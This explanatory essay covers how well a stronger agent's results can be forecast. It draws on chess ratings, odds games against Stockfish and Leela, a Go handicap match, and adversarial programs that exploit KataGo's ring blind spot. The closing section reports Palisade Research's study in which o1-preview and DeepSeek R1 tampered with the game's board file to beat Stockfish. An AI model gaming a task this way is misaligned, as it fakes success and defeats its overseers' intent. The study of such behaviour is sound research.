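# When the outcomes of a stronger agent are actually predictable

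## Predicting who wins without predicting the moves

Outcome prediction means using an agent's goal and ability to forecast the result it will bring about, without forecasting its individual actions. A casual chess player who cannot predict a world champion's next move does this when betting on the champion to win. Outcome prediction matters in AI safety because some writers use it to forecast that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would defeat humanity in a conflict.

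The usual starting point is *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a short essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky asks what a person who calls Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, a highly intelligent player expects to see. Yudkowsky is a weak player, so when he guesses Kasparov's next move he can only pick whatever looks best to him, and he would make the same guess for a lesser grandmaster, whom he calls Mr. G. His belief that Kasparov is better than Mr. G instead predicts what kind of position a game between them will end in. The game can end in a win for Kasparov, a draw or a win for Mr. G, and believing that Kasparov is stronger means putting more probability on the first. This is very vague about where the pieces will stand, but it is still a real prediction because a vast number of possible final positions would refute it.

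In his other example, which has no opponent, a friend in an unfamiliar city offers to drive him to the airport. At each junction he doesn't know whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and had to take a completely different route.

Yudkowsky finds this odd as a scientific prediction and compares it with two more familiar kinds. One can predict the planets' positions by starting from their present ones and running a model forward step by step. For simpler systems, a formula skips the steps. If a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute, it will show heads after a hundred minutes because a hundred is even. The coin formula works equally well for minute 37, whereas the passenger's model of the drive predicts only the end point, and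 the passenger can use it without even knowing where the car started.

The prediction does require some knowledge of the friend. Yudkowsky names three things: the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. In the chess example, he claims to know Kasparov's motives only "within the confines of the chess board". People who repeat that example often leave these conditions out.

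### Where the idea comes from

Dennett (1971) described a close relative of this reasoning decades earlier in *Intentional Systems*, which considers how a person might predict a chess computer's moves. The person could trace the machine's physical state or follow its program, but the best machines were already too complex for either. The remaining option is to assume the machine is rational, work out the best move given its goals, the rules it must obey and the information it has, and predict that move. Dennett called this the intentional stance and considered its predictions precarious. They go wrong if the predictor has mistaken the machine's goals or information, if no single move is clearly best, if the machine has a design flaw, or if the predictor is worse than the machine at finding good moves.

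Yudkowsky starts from that last case. A weak player who treats Kasparov as rational still gets his moves wrong but can predict the result. Dennett came close to this point in a later essay, "True Believers", excerpted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*. An ordinary person overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone and learns that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and will buy wine on the way. The listener predicts that a car will stop in the drive and that two people will get out with a bottle. A Martian physicist makes the same prediction by computing the path of every particle, which includes working out that the car will brake at a junction and avoid a collision. The listener's success looks like magic to the Martian, because the listener knows nothing about the junction.

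### Vingean uncertainty

This state of mind is called Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell's rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that extrapolation breaks down once minds greater than our own exist. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment, accepts part of that conclusion. It defines the term as being less sure of a smarter agent's exact actions and more sure of their final outcome, and it rejects the idea that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves.

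Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in a match in the 1990s, played chess far better than its programmers did. Anyone who could always predict its moves could play at least as well by making those moves, so the programmers could not have predicted them unaided. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts this claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. A reader comments there that a person could in theory carry out Deep Blue's calculations by hand. That is true, but it would take far too long, and the principle concerns prediction without a machine's help.

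Confidence in the result is harder to explain, and Arbital does so with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, you write down a probability for every legal option. If there are 20 legal moves and you know nothing useful, you can give each one 5 per cent. RandomBlue is a program that picks its move at random according to your probabilities.

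On any given turn, then, you give each move the same probability for both programs. If you think Deep Blue has a 5 per cent chance of making a certain pawn move, you must think RandomBlue does too. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. In an earlier version of the thought experiment, Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), the random player draws its moves from Yudkowsky's own guesses about Kasparov's. He points out that it would play worse than he does, because he always makes the best move he can see and the random player makes that move only some of the time.

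You should also react to a surprise from the two opponents in opposite ways. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should expect to do worse than you did before. Deep Blue picks the move it rates highest, so it rated this one above every other, including the one you thought best. Your favourite may have been worse than it looked, but for an unlikely move to beat all the others, it most probably has a merit you missed, such as sacrificing the queen to force checkmate. When RandomBlue makes the same move, it has picked it by chance, so you still have good reason to think the move poor and should expect to win sooner.

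An observer can assign the same probabilities to two players' moves and still expect different results. Suppose one person knows the four-digit code to a combination lock and another is guessing. An onlooker who doesn't know the code gives every digit a one-in-ten chance, whoever is at the lock, but expects the first person to open it and gives the second a 1-in-10,000 chance. The difference lies in how the digits entered relate to the code, which the probabilities for individual digits don't capture. Deep Blue's moves are similarly related to the moves that win. Chess hides nothing from the players, so an observer with unlimited computing power could work out both the winning moves and Deep Blue's choices, and would then predict the moves as well as the result. Arbital therefore attributes the effect to the observer's limits, which it calls a lack of logical omniscience.

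Unpredictable moves are not by themselves a sign of strength. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* notes that if your opponent moves completely at random, you can't guess the moves but can still predict that you will win. To predict the winner, an observer has to know beforehand whether the opponent is strong or moving at random.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, describes in *Vingean Agency* what an observer can conclude in the pure case. Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and perhaps more, and he expects her to pursue her goals effectively. He cannot predict her actions, but he can expect them to work at least as well as the best plan he can think of. That minimum may be low. If Bob sees no way for Alice to get what she wants, her greater intelligence does not prove that one exists. If he later overtakes her, he can predict her steps directly and no longer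 needs to reason this way.

### How sure the prediction can be

Chess is unusual in that it puts a number on the forecast. The Elo rating system gives every player a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected score between the players. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

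A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. A player's expected score, E, depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings, and every 400 points multiplies the ratio of their expected scores by ten. A player rated 400 points higher than the opponent has an E of 1/(1 + 10^−1), or about 0.91. At 800 points, E is 1/(1 + 10^−2), or about 0.99.

The largest gap in the table below comes from *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, in which the blogger titotal, an amateur rated about 1100, played the chess program Stockfish 14, which has an estimated rating of 3549. The gap of 2,449 points gives an exponent of 2,449/400, or about 6.12, and 10^6.12 is about 1.3 million.

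| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.909 | 0.091 (1 in 11) |
| 800 | 0.990 | 0.0099 (1 in 101) |
| 2,449 | 0.99999925 | 0.00000075 (about 1 in 1.3 million) |

These figures are expected scores, which count a draw as half a win, so they aren't strictly chances of winning. An expected score of 1 in 1.3 million could mean one win in 1.3 million games, or two draws and no wins in the same number. People often read it as a chance of winning, as titotal does, and with a rating gap this large, that changes little.

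The bigger problem is that nobody can check the formula at such large rating gaps. Even at moderate gaps, its predictions differ from real results. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, reports figures from the chess statistician Jeff Sonas on games between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents rated below 2000. In 199 games over 15 months, the favourites scored 192 points, or 96.5 per cent. Every gap was above 600 points, where the formula gives the favourite at least 96.9 per cent. That is a small error for the favourites, but the error for the underdogs may be much larger proportionally. If every gap had been 750 points, the formula would have given the weaker players about 2.6 points in total, and they scored 7.

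FIDE, the international chess federation, had long counted any rating gap above 400 points as exactly 400 when it updated ratings. In October 2025 it dropped that cap for players rated 2650 and above. Sonas thought a cap at 500 or 600 would have matched real results a little better than no cap.

Against a machine, the formula might instead overstate the weaker player's chances. Human grandmasters get tired and careless, and titotal jokes that the odds of beating Magnus Carlsen, rated 2853, would depend mostly on whether Carlsen was drunk. Stockfish doesn't get tired or careless, and titotal guesses that the true chance against it is well below 1 in 1.3 million, roughly the chance of stumbling on a bug in the code. The ratings are also uncertain. An online calculator produced the 1100 from ratings on a chess website, and the engine's rating is an estimate. nem's *Just how good are modern chess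 computers* gives the later Stockfish 17 a rating of 3640, and with that rating the same formula yields about 1 in 2.2 million. It seems safest to treat all such figures as meaning "almost never".

The formula also ranks all players on a single scale of strength, so if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C even more easily. Some contests, such as rock-paper-scissors, don't work like that. According to a summary of a 2020 DeepMind paper in a LessWrong comment, *Serious question*, many games have a general dimension of skill, but players at a similar level can still form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These cycles shrink towards the top level of skill, which should make predictions about very strong players slightly more reliable, though a particular opponent may still know how to exploit a weakness in one of them.

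### Coins, pinballs and thermostats

An obvious objection is that being able to predict an outcome without predicting the steps has little to do with intelligence. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but in 10,000 tosses the number of heads will almost certainly fall between 4,800 and 5,200. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* makes the same objection using pinball, pointing out that we cannot calculate the ball's path off the bumpers, but we know that gravity, which is not intelligent, will bring it to the hole at the bottom.

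The objection is right that unpredictable steps can add up to a predictable total without any goal. The difference is in what the predictor has to know. To forecast the total for the coin, it is enough to know the chance of heads on each toss and that the tosses are independent. Another commenter replies similarly about pinball, saying that the probabilities for every bounce are enough to work out where the ball ends up, and that knowing what the machine is for would add nothing. With Kasparov, a weak player's probabilities for every move are not enough to predict the winner, and the player must also know that Kasparov is trying to win. RandomBlue proves this, since its moves have the same probabilities but lead to the opposite result.

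Obstacles affect the two kinds of prediction differently. William James drew the contrast in *The Principles of Psychology*, in a passage that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* quotes. Iron filings drawn to a magnet will press forever against a card that covers its poles and never go around it, but Romeo will climb a wall to reach Juliet. The filings' path is fixed and their end depends on accidents, while Romeo's end is fixed and his path can change. Similarly, covering the hole in a pinball machine changes where the ball comes to rest, but closing a road to the airport only changes the friend's route.

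The two forecasts also differ in how likely the result is by chance. Nearly all possible sequences of 10,000 coin tosses contain close to half heads, but very few sequences of random turns through a city end at the airport. Forecasting a result that chance would almost never produce requires a reason to think that something is steering towards it.

A system can steer toward an outcome without being intelligent. One commenter objects that Yudkowsky makes ordinary control systems seem mysterious. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature for months, though you cannot predict when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The temperature holds steady because the thermostat turns the heating on or off to keep it there. This objection seems correct, and it makes the idea less strange but no less useful. Such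 a forecast fails when the heater is too small for a cold night, because the room will then fall below 20°C however well the thermostat works.

### What the prediction takes for granted

A forecast of the result from an agent's goal and ability depends on six premises, which spell out Yudkowsky's three conditions on the friend in a little more detail.

1. **The predictor knows the goal.** If the friend secretly means to drive to the coast, good driving only makes arrival at the airport less likely. Arbital allows a partial exception: someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. That supports a forecast about the means, but not about the final result.
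2. **The goal stays the same.** A friend who hears halfway that a child is in hospital will turn the car round.
3. **The actions and the rules are fixed.** The weak player's confidence in Kasparov assumes that nobody moves the pieces while he is out of the room.
4. **The position is winnable.** No skill saves a player whom the opponent can force into checkmate, and titotal beat Stockfish in nine games out of ten when it started without its queen.
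5. **The skill holds in the situation at hand.** The friend must know this city, and a fine driver who has never seen it (and has no map) may miss the flight.
6. **The behaviour serves the goal.** A person can want to reach the airport, know the way, and still take the familiar turning to the office out of habit.

These premises are easy to overlook in chess because a tournament supplies nearly all of them. The players want to win, they start with equal pieces, an arbiter enforces the rules, and each player's rating comes from earlier games under the same conditions. An Elo gap summarizes results under those conditions and doesn't measure how much of the advantage would remain if one of them changed.

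Tic-tac-toe is a simple test case for the fourth premise. Two people who know the basic strategy will always draw, because each can block every line the other tries to complete. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect player can only draw against such a person. A superintelligence would therefore also draw, even if it had proved deep theorems about the game, because there is no better move for it to find. It would often win against a small child who leaves lines open, so the forecast of a draw depends on the opponent playing well. The superintelligence's moves need not be mysterious either, since a person can list the good ones in advance.

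All this assumes that tic-tac-toe is a closed domain, where every permitted action and possible result is listed in advance. Arbital adds that a computer playing the game is also a physical object. If it could use its circuits as a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch the human, it would have more options than the nine squares. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky therefore calls a game "logical" if its rules hold like laws of physics and nothing exists outside the board, and a draw is certain only in this version of tic-tac-toe.

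## Superhuman chess and Go programs that lose

A far stronger player can lose even when the rules are fixed and both sides are trying to win. The starting position may be too bad for skill to overcome, or the opponent may know a weakness that the stronger player's rating doesn't reflect. Chess and Go are good games for studying this because programs now play them much better than any human, and anyone can set up the board to a program's disadvantage.

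### Stockfish without its queen

A chess player can make a game against a much weaker opponent competitive by giving odds, which means starting with pieces missing. titotal used odds to find out how much extra material an amateur rated about 1100 needs against Stockfish at full strength. From the normal starting position, such a player would almost never win.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's extra material | titotal's win rate |
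|---|---|---|
| Queen | 30% | About 90% |
| Two bishops | 18% | About 50% |
| Rook | 14% | About 2% |

The material figures use the traditional values of 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Each side normally starts with 39 points, so Stockfish has 30 without its queen. The samples are small. titotal played ten games at queen odds and lost only one, after blundering a queen. At rook odds, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. titotal played a few games at knight odds and lost them all.

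titotal's method was to avoid blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. An even trade leaves the difference in points unchanged but makes it a larger share of what remains. At queen odds, titotal starts with 39 points against 30. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 against 18, and a lead of 30 per cent has grown to 50 per cent. Stockfish also needs pieces to trap pieces, so every trade leaves it with fewer ways to catch an amateur out.

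A rook is traditionally worth only one point less than two bishops, but titotal did far worse at rook odds than at two-bishop odds. A rook starts in the corner and is usually most useful late in the game, so in the opening titotal was in effect playing Stockfish with equal material. By the time the extra rook could come into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

titotal concludes that some shortage of resources will always be too large for intelligence to overcome, and offers this as a reply to people who think that a superintelligent AI would obviously defeat humanity. For chess, the experiment supports the conclusion. Two missing bishops were enough to cancel a rating gap of about 2,450 points. How large the shortage would have to be outside chess is another matter, and titotal says that the experiment reveals very little about it.

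The value of a handicap also depends on who receives it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title just below grandmaster), about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Weak players blunder pieces so often that one extra piece makes little difference. titotal's father, who played in local tournaments, could win without his queen when titotal was a child.

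### Programs trained to play from behind

Stockfish is poorly suited to handicap games because, when it looks ahead, it assumes that each side will play the best move it can find. This makes sense in an even position, where a move that works only if the opponent errs may backfire. But when Stockfish starts without a queen, every move loses against perfect replies. Suppose one move loses slowly to replies any club player could find, while another loses faster, but only if the human finds five difficult replies in a row. Stockfish will choose the first, although the second offers a much better chance against a person.

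The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess program, have made versions for playing at odds. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post that charts the results of one of these bots, explains that it learned to exploit human weaknesses by training with a model of how people in general play. A commenter, who is unsure of the details, adds that the training opponents were Maia networks, which imitate human moves. The commenter also says that the bot doesn't consult Maia during a game, and that until recently it played worse if it searched too far ahead, because it would find the refutations of its own best moves. Stockfish has the same problem, because a trap looks like a bad move to any program that finds the correct reply and assumes the opponent will play it.

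The bots also avoid trades. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, points out that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, which is titotal's reasoning applied to the side with less material. Another forum member had suggested that the bots' style would probably work less well against other engines. Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers, disagreed. In tests against programs that learned from human games, the odds bots were far better than normal engines at giving odds, and he thought they still had a smaller but clear advantage when the opponent was a conventional engine.

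Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a November 2025 event at a chess club that tested the bots more strictly than online games usually do. Each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws. The bot played up to 12 games at once at blitz speed, which normally gives each player only a few minutes per game. In the 31 games it started without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. A player rated about 2321 would be expected to get the same 71 per cent score against them.

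Most of the bot's wins came from complicated tactics that a master could usually work out with enough time. The humans who won simplified the game into a winning ending, and they had to play almost perfectly. Lichess, the website that hosted the games, uses Stockfish to give each player an accuracy score. No human won with a score below 97 per cent, and some lost with scores of 90 to 92 per cent. Twelve of the 17 people who played at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players' ratings often lag behind their ability, so the bot may have done even better than it appears from the figures.

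In blitz, the bot usually beats top grandmasters at rook odds. The Leela Chess Zero project counted 59 games against identified grandmasters from the world's top 50, most of them played with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move. The bot won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest human players, had played three matches by July 2025. He drew with the queen-odds bot at bullet chess, which is faster than blitz, then lost two blitz matches, 14–2 at knight odds and 9½–4½ at rook odds. Kaufman reports that the rook-odds loss surprised Nakamura, who had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

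Kaufman then offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could outscore, over 30 consecutive blitz games, a bot that gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) gives the results. With three minutes per player, the bot scored over 86 per cent in roughly the first 300 games, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. International masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, won the prize. He was behind after the first day but won 20 to 14 overall. The runner-up, Felix Xie, lost 25 to 32.

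Thinking time makes a large difference to all these results. The rook-odds bot performed like a player rated 2909 in the blitz games against top grandmasters and 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates the usual difference in quality between blitz and slow chess at about 500 points, so a gap of nearly 600 suggests that playing quickly hurts people slightly more in handicap games. In the queen-for-knight challenge, players took more than 70 moves on average to beat the bot, so even one extra second per move would add more than a minute of thinking time to an average win.

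The clock does not explain the whole difference between Leela and Stockfish. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a human needs to be close to international master strength, or about 2400, to break even with the queen-odds bot in blitz. By a rough calculation, if slow play were worth 600 points here too, a player rated around 1800 would break even in a slow game. But titotal, rated about 1100, won nine games out of ten against Stockfish with the same handicap.

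By December 2025 the odds bots had played more than a million games online, but the results probably overstate their strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start to win consistently either stop or switch to harder odds, while people who keep losing stay interested and carry on. Players may also copy the bot's fast pace and make more mistakes than usual. A commenter adds that the games are unrated and a rematch is always available, so people may resign early. One user who played over a thousand games also distorted the figures, producing a visible spike in the results for one rating band. The Jerusalem match avoided most of these problems by using a fixed schedule and paying for good results.

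The Leela results show that the fourth premise, that the position is winnable, depends on the opponent as well as the board. With perfect play on both sides, a player who starts a rook down should lose. The bot often wins anyway because its opponents make mistakes and it learned in training to play for them. titotal's figures measured how well Stockfish plays at odds, and a more suitable program can do much better.

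Even so, titotal's general point holds, because the bots still lose when their handicap is large enough. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess in their life, needed about nine attempts, including one stalemate, to beat a bot that was missing both bishops and both knights. By the end, the bot had so few pieces left that the beginner could consider every reply it might make.

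### A two-stone head start in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The weaker player can start with extra stones on the board to even up the contest.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, played three games against KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program. He had a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Many experts had said a single win would be a success, and some analysts thought a human might need six stones. Shin won the match 2–1, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

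Shin lost the first game after KataGo opened with a strange second move. In *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, he told Son that the move may have lost KataGo about a point but made his month of preparation useless. In the second game, he followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* explains that this settled a quarter of the board early and left less room for complications. Trading pieces did much the same for titotal. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

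Shin remarked that KataGo "doesn't take desperate risks" even when behind. If that is right, KataGo has the same trouble with handicaps as Stockfish, and a Go program trained against models of human players might do better. Three games are too few to show how large a fair handicap would be, and Shin wasn't confident he could win consistently with two stones. But the experts had been too pessimistic about him. They knew how far ahead KataGo was in even games but had much less evidence about how much of that lead it would keep in handicap games.

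### A weak player that beats KataGo

Shin needed a head start against KataGo, but other opponents have beaten it from the normal starting position. One of them is a program that plays Go badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues built it for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) to test whether a program that is superhuman on average also performs well against an opponent looking for its weaknesses.

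KataGo learned by playing against itself. The attacking program, called an adversary, played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but they did not use its weights directly. The adversary started by playing at random and would have lost nearly every game to the full program, so the researchers first trained it against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

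The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when the players pass one after the other. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go, and it won 99.9 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. The researchers then blocked KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

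The researchers repeated the training against the repaired version, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new adversary learned to exploit a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the group and captures it. For most of the game KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the group.

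KataGo loses to the adversary less often when it searches more, but it still loses most games. Researchers measure its search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, yet the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against it. At ten million visits, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, and the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

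Amateur Go players can beat the adversary, however, so it is not simply a stronger Go player than KataGo. The results form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in which amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats the amateurs.

A person can also learn the attack. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, as an amateur. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then carried out the attack without a computer's help, winning more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, enough for a human professional to be almost certain of beating any opponent.

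Other strong Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. Even these low win rates are surprising for a player that loses to amateurs. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero by playing the attack himself, and other people have since used it against several more programs.

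### Attempts to repair KataGo

A strong player can easily teach a beginner to defend against the ring attack, so it should be possible to teach KataGo to do the same. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of doing this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against each resulting program.

KataGo's developers had already tried the simplest defence. From December 2022 they started a small share of its training games, well under 1 per cent, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but adversaries with further training started winning again. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, a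 vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's network design.

| Defence | Win rate of a new adversary at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. One adversary, after using less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits against the program that had gone through nine rounds, but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. Defending against a known attack also took little computing power. But the repaired programs lacked a general understanding of rings. Each new adversary used rings with slightly different sizes and surroundings, which humans find equally easy to handle, and the defence learned from one variation did not carry over to the next.

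One adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and could not capture one in return, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. It won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, but did less well when KataGo searched more. Pelrine also learned one of the newer ring attacks and used it to beat a repaired KataGo by hand, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

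The vision transformer's losses show that KataGo's network design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program's only opponent then misjudges rings in the same way and never exploits the mistake. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or generating attacks more efficiently so that a program can practise against many more of them. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind would make exploiting KataGo impractical. The failure of the three defences doesn't rule that out, because those repairs were modest and nobody has tried a very large one.

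A result from a digital card game also suggests that evenly matched programs can differ greatly in how exploitable they are. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) found that programs closely matched against each other ended up 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained specifically to beat it. The study ran that training only once per program, so the exact figure is uncertain.

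### Whether skill is a single scale

KataGo's rating accurately summarises its results against the opponents it usually meets. Suppose a program wins 99 per cent of its games against each of 999 ordinary opponents and loses every game to one who knows a trick. If it plays all 1,000 equally often, it still wins 98.9 per cent overall, and its rating hardly changes. Anyone who used that rating to predict its games against the last opponent would be wrong every time.

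Stockfish also has a weakness that its rating doesn't reflect. In a fortress, the weaker side arranges its pieces so that the stronger side cannot break through, however much extra material it has. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra rooks that can't do anything useful, and Black can safely move the king back and forth for the rest of the game. A human can see that this is a draw. Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White until its search reaches the 50-move rule, which allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. Leela Chess Zero does no better on fortresses.

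According to a commenter on the post, the weakness has lasted because Stockfish's developers accept a change only after testing it in a long series of games between versions of the program. Fortresses are rare in those games, and historically the strength gained by recognising them has not justified the added complexity. The weakness also does much less damage than KataGo's. A blind spot affects the forecast only if the opponent can steer the game into it. KataGo's opponents can create a ring on purpose and win with it, whereas a fortress usually earns a draw at best, and a human has to survive against Stockfish long enough to build one.

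Yudkowsky defends a single scale in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a short story from 2025. Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player, believes that nobody can simply be better than he is because all good players have different strengths. He gives himself a 40 per cent chance against a visiting international master and loses badly. Another character, Tessa, tells him that players don't need to have a single number inside their heads for ratings to work. A rating works as long as cycles are rare among players of clearly different strength.

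Tessa then describes the rating difference as a summary of many small differences between two players. For every possible chess position, she imagines an arrow that shows which player would probably make the better move, and by how much. If about 90 per cent of the arrows point towards one player, that player will win most of the games, even though the other would choose better in some positions.

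Her picture can also explain KataGo's losses, because she weights the arrows by the positions that are likely to come up when those two players meet. KataGo would choose a better move than the adversary in almost any ordinary position, but the adversary wins by creating positions that ordinary opponents almost never create and that KataGo judges terribly. The single scale therefore works well for typical opponents but fails for one that can steer the game into such positions. Wang and colleagues point out that if cycles shrink towards the top level of skill, results involving a program as strong as KataGo should mostly follow a single scale. Their adversary's wins over KataGo are a clear exception to that pattern.

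Tessa also says that other international masters might be able to find and exploit the visitor's weaknesses, but that this doesn't mean Mr. Humman could. What happened with KataGo largely supports her point. Players had used the program as a training partner since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the ring weakness. Another program found it by practising against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and Pelrine then learned it from the records of those games. Someone betting on a much stronger player should therefore ask whether the opponent has been able to practise against that player, or to learn from someone who has.

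## Chess when the rules are not enforced

In all the games described so far, the players could only make legal moves. Even the program that beat KataGo had to follow the rules of Go because the software allowed nothing else. If a player can also access the computer that runs the game, knowing who is better at chess is no longer enough to predict the result.

Palisade Research, which studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, set up games of this kind in early 2025. It told seven language models to win against Stockfish, which none of them was likely to do within the rules. Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish described the results in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. Specification gaming means satisfying the wording of a task in a way its author did not intend.

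Each model worked as an agent, using tools over many steps, and entered its moves by typing commands on a computer. Before moving, it could reason in a scratchpad that the researchers could read. According to Fortune (2025), many of the models cheated by getting their moves from Stockfish or overwriting the program that ran the game.

TIME reports that the researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere with the game in 37 per cent of its trials and succeeded in 6 per cent. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11 per cent and never succeeded. None of the other five models (o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B-Preview) tried without a hint from the researchers. In one trial, o1-preview was losing and wrote that its task was to win against a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then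 changed the computer's record of where the pieces stood, and its opponent resigned.

Klein, in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, describes a version of the prompt that called Stockfish "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion". With that wording, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from almost never interfering to doing so more than two-thirds of the time.

The rates are approximate. Jeffrey Ladish, one of the researchers, told TIME that developers often change their models without telling users, so the same test might give different results later. In preliminary tests o1-preview interfered more often, but the researchers left those results out because the rate later dropped, possibly after OpenAI tightened the model's guardrails. R1 became so popular during the study that its service was unstable, which gave the model less time to think. The study therefore probably underestimates how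 often R1 could succeed.

Judging only by o1-preview's playing strength, a forecaster would have predicted a loss in every game. If o1-preview never won by ordinary play, that forecast would have been right in about 94 per cent of trials. It was more accurate than the forecast that o1-preview would interfere in every game because it would do whatever made the computer record a win. The model tried to interfere in little more than a third of trials, and about five in six of those attempts failed. Nobody could have predicted the other 6 per cent of results, which were wins by interference, from a chess rating.

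### Whether the models cheated

Some critics objected to calling this cheating. López and Alfaro's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* reports the biologist Carl Bergstrom's objection that the models used the moves available to them to solve the task they were given.

Changing a game file is cheating in a tournament, but it is ordinary work for a programmer checking that Stockfish resigns when it should. Palisade's models had an opponent they couldn't beat, a computer they could explore and an instruction to win. This situation may have looked more like a puzzle than a tournament. But nearly all chess games follow the same well-known rules, and five of the seven models left the game alone when they had no hint.

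A forecaster has to know how the models will interpret the task, but doesn't have to decide whether they deserve blame. David Joerg, who works for Chess.com, told Klein that AI is "extremely literal" and that people who want it to follow their rules must state them exactly. If he is right, clearer instructions should make the behaviour much easier to predict.

### Newer models and clearer instructions

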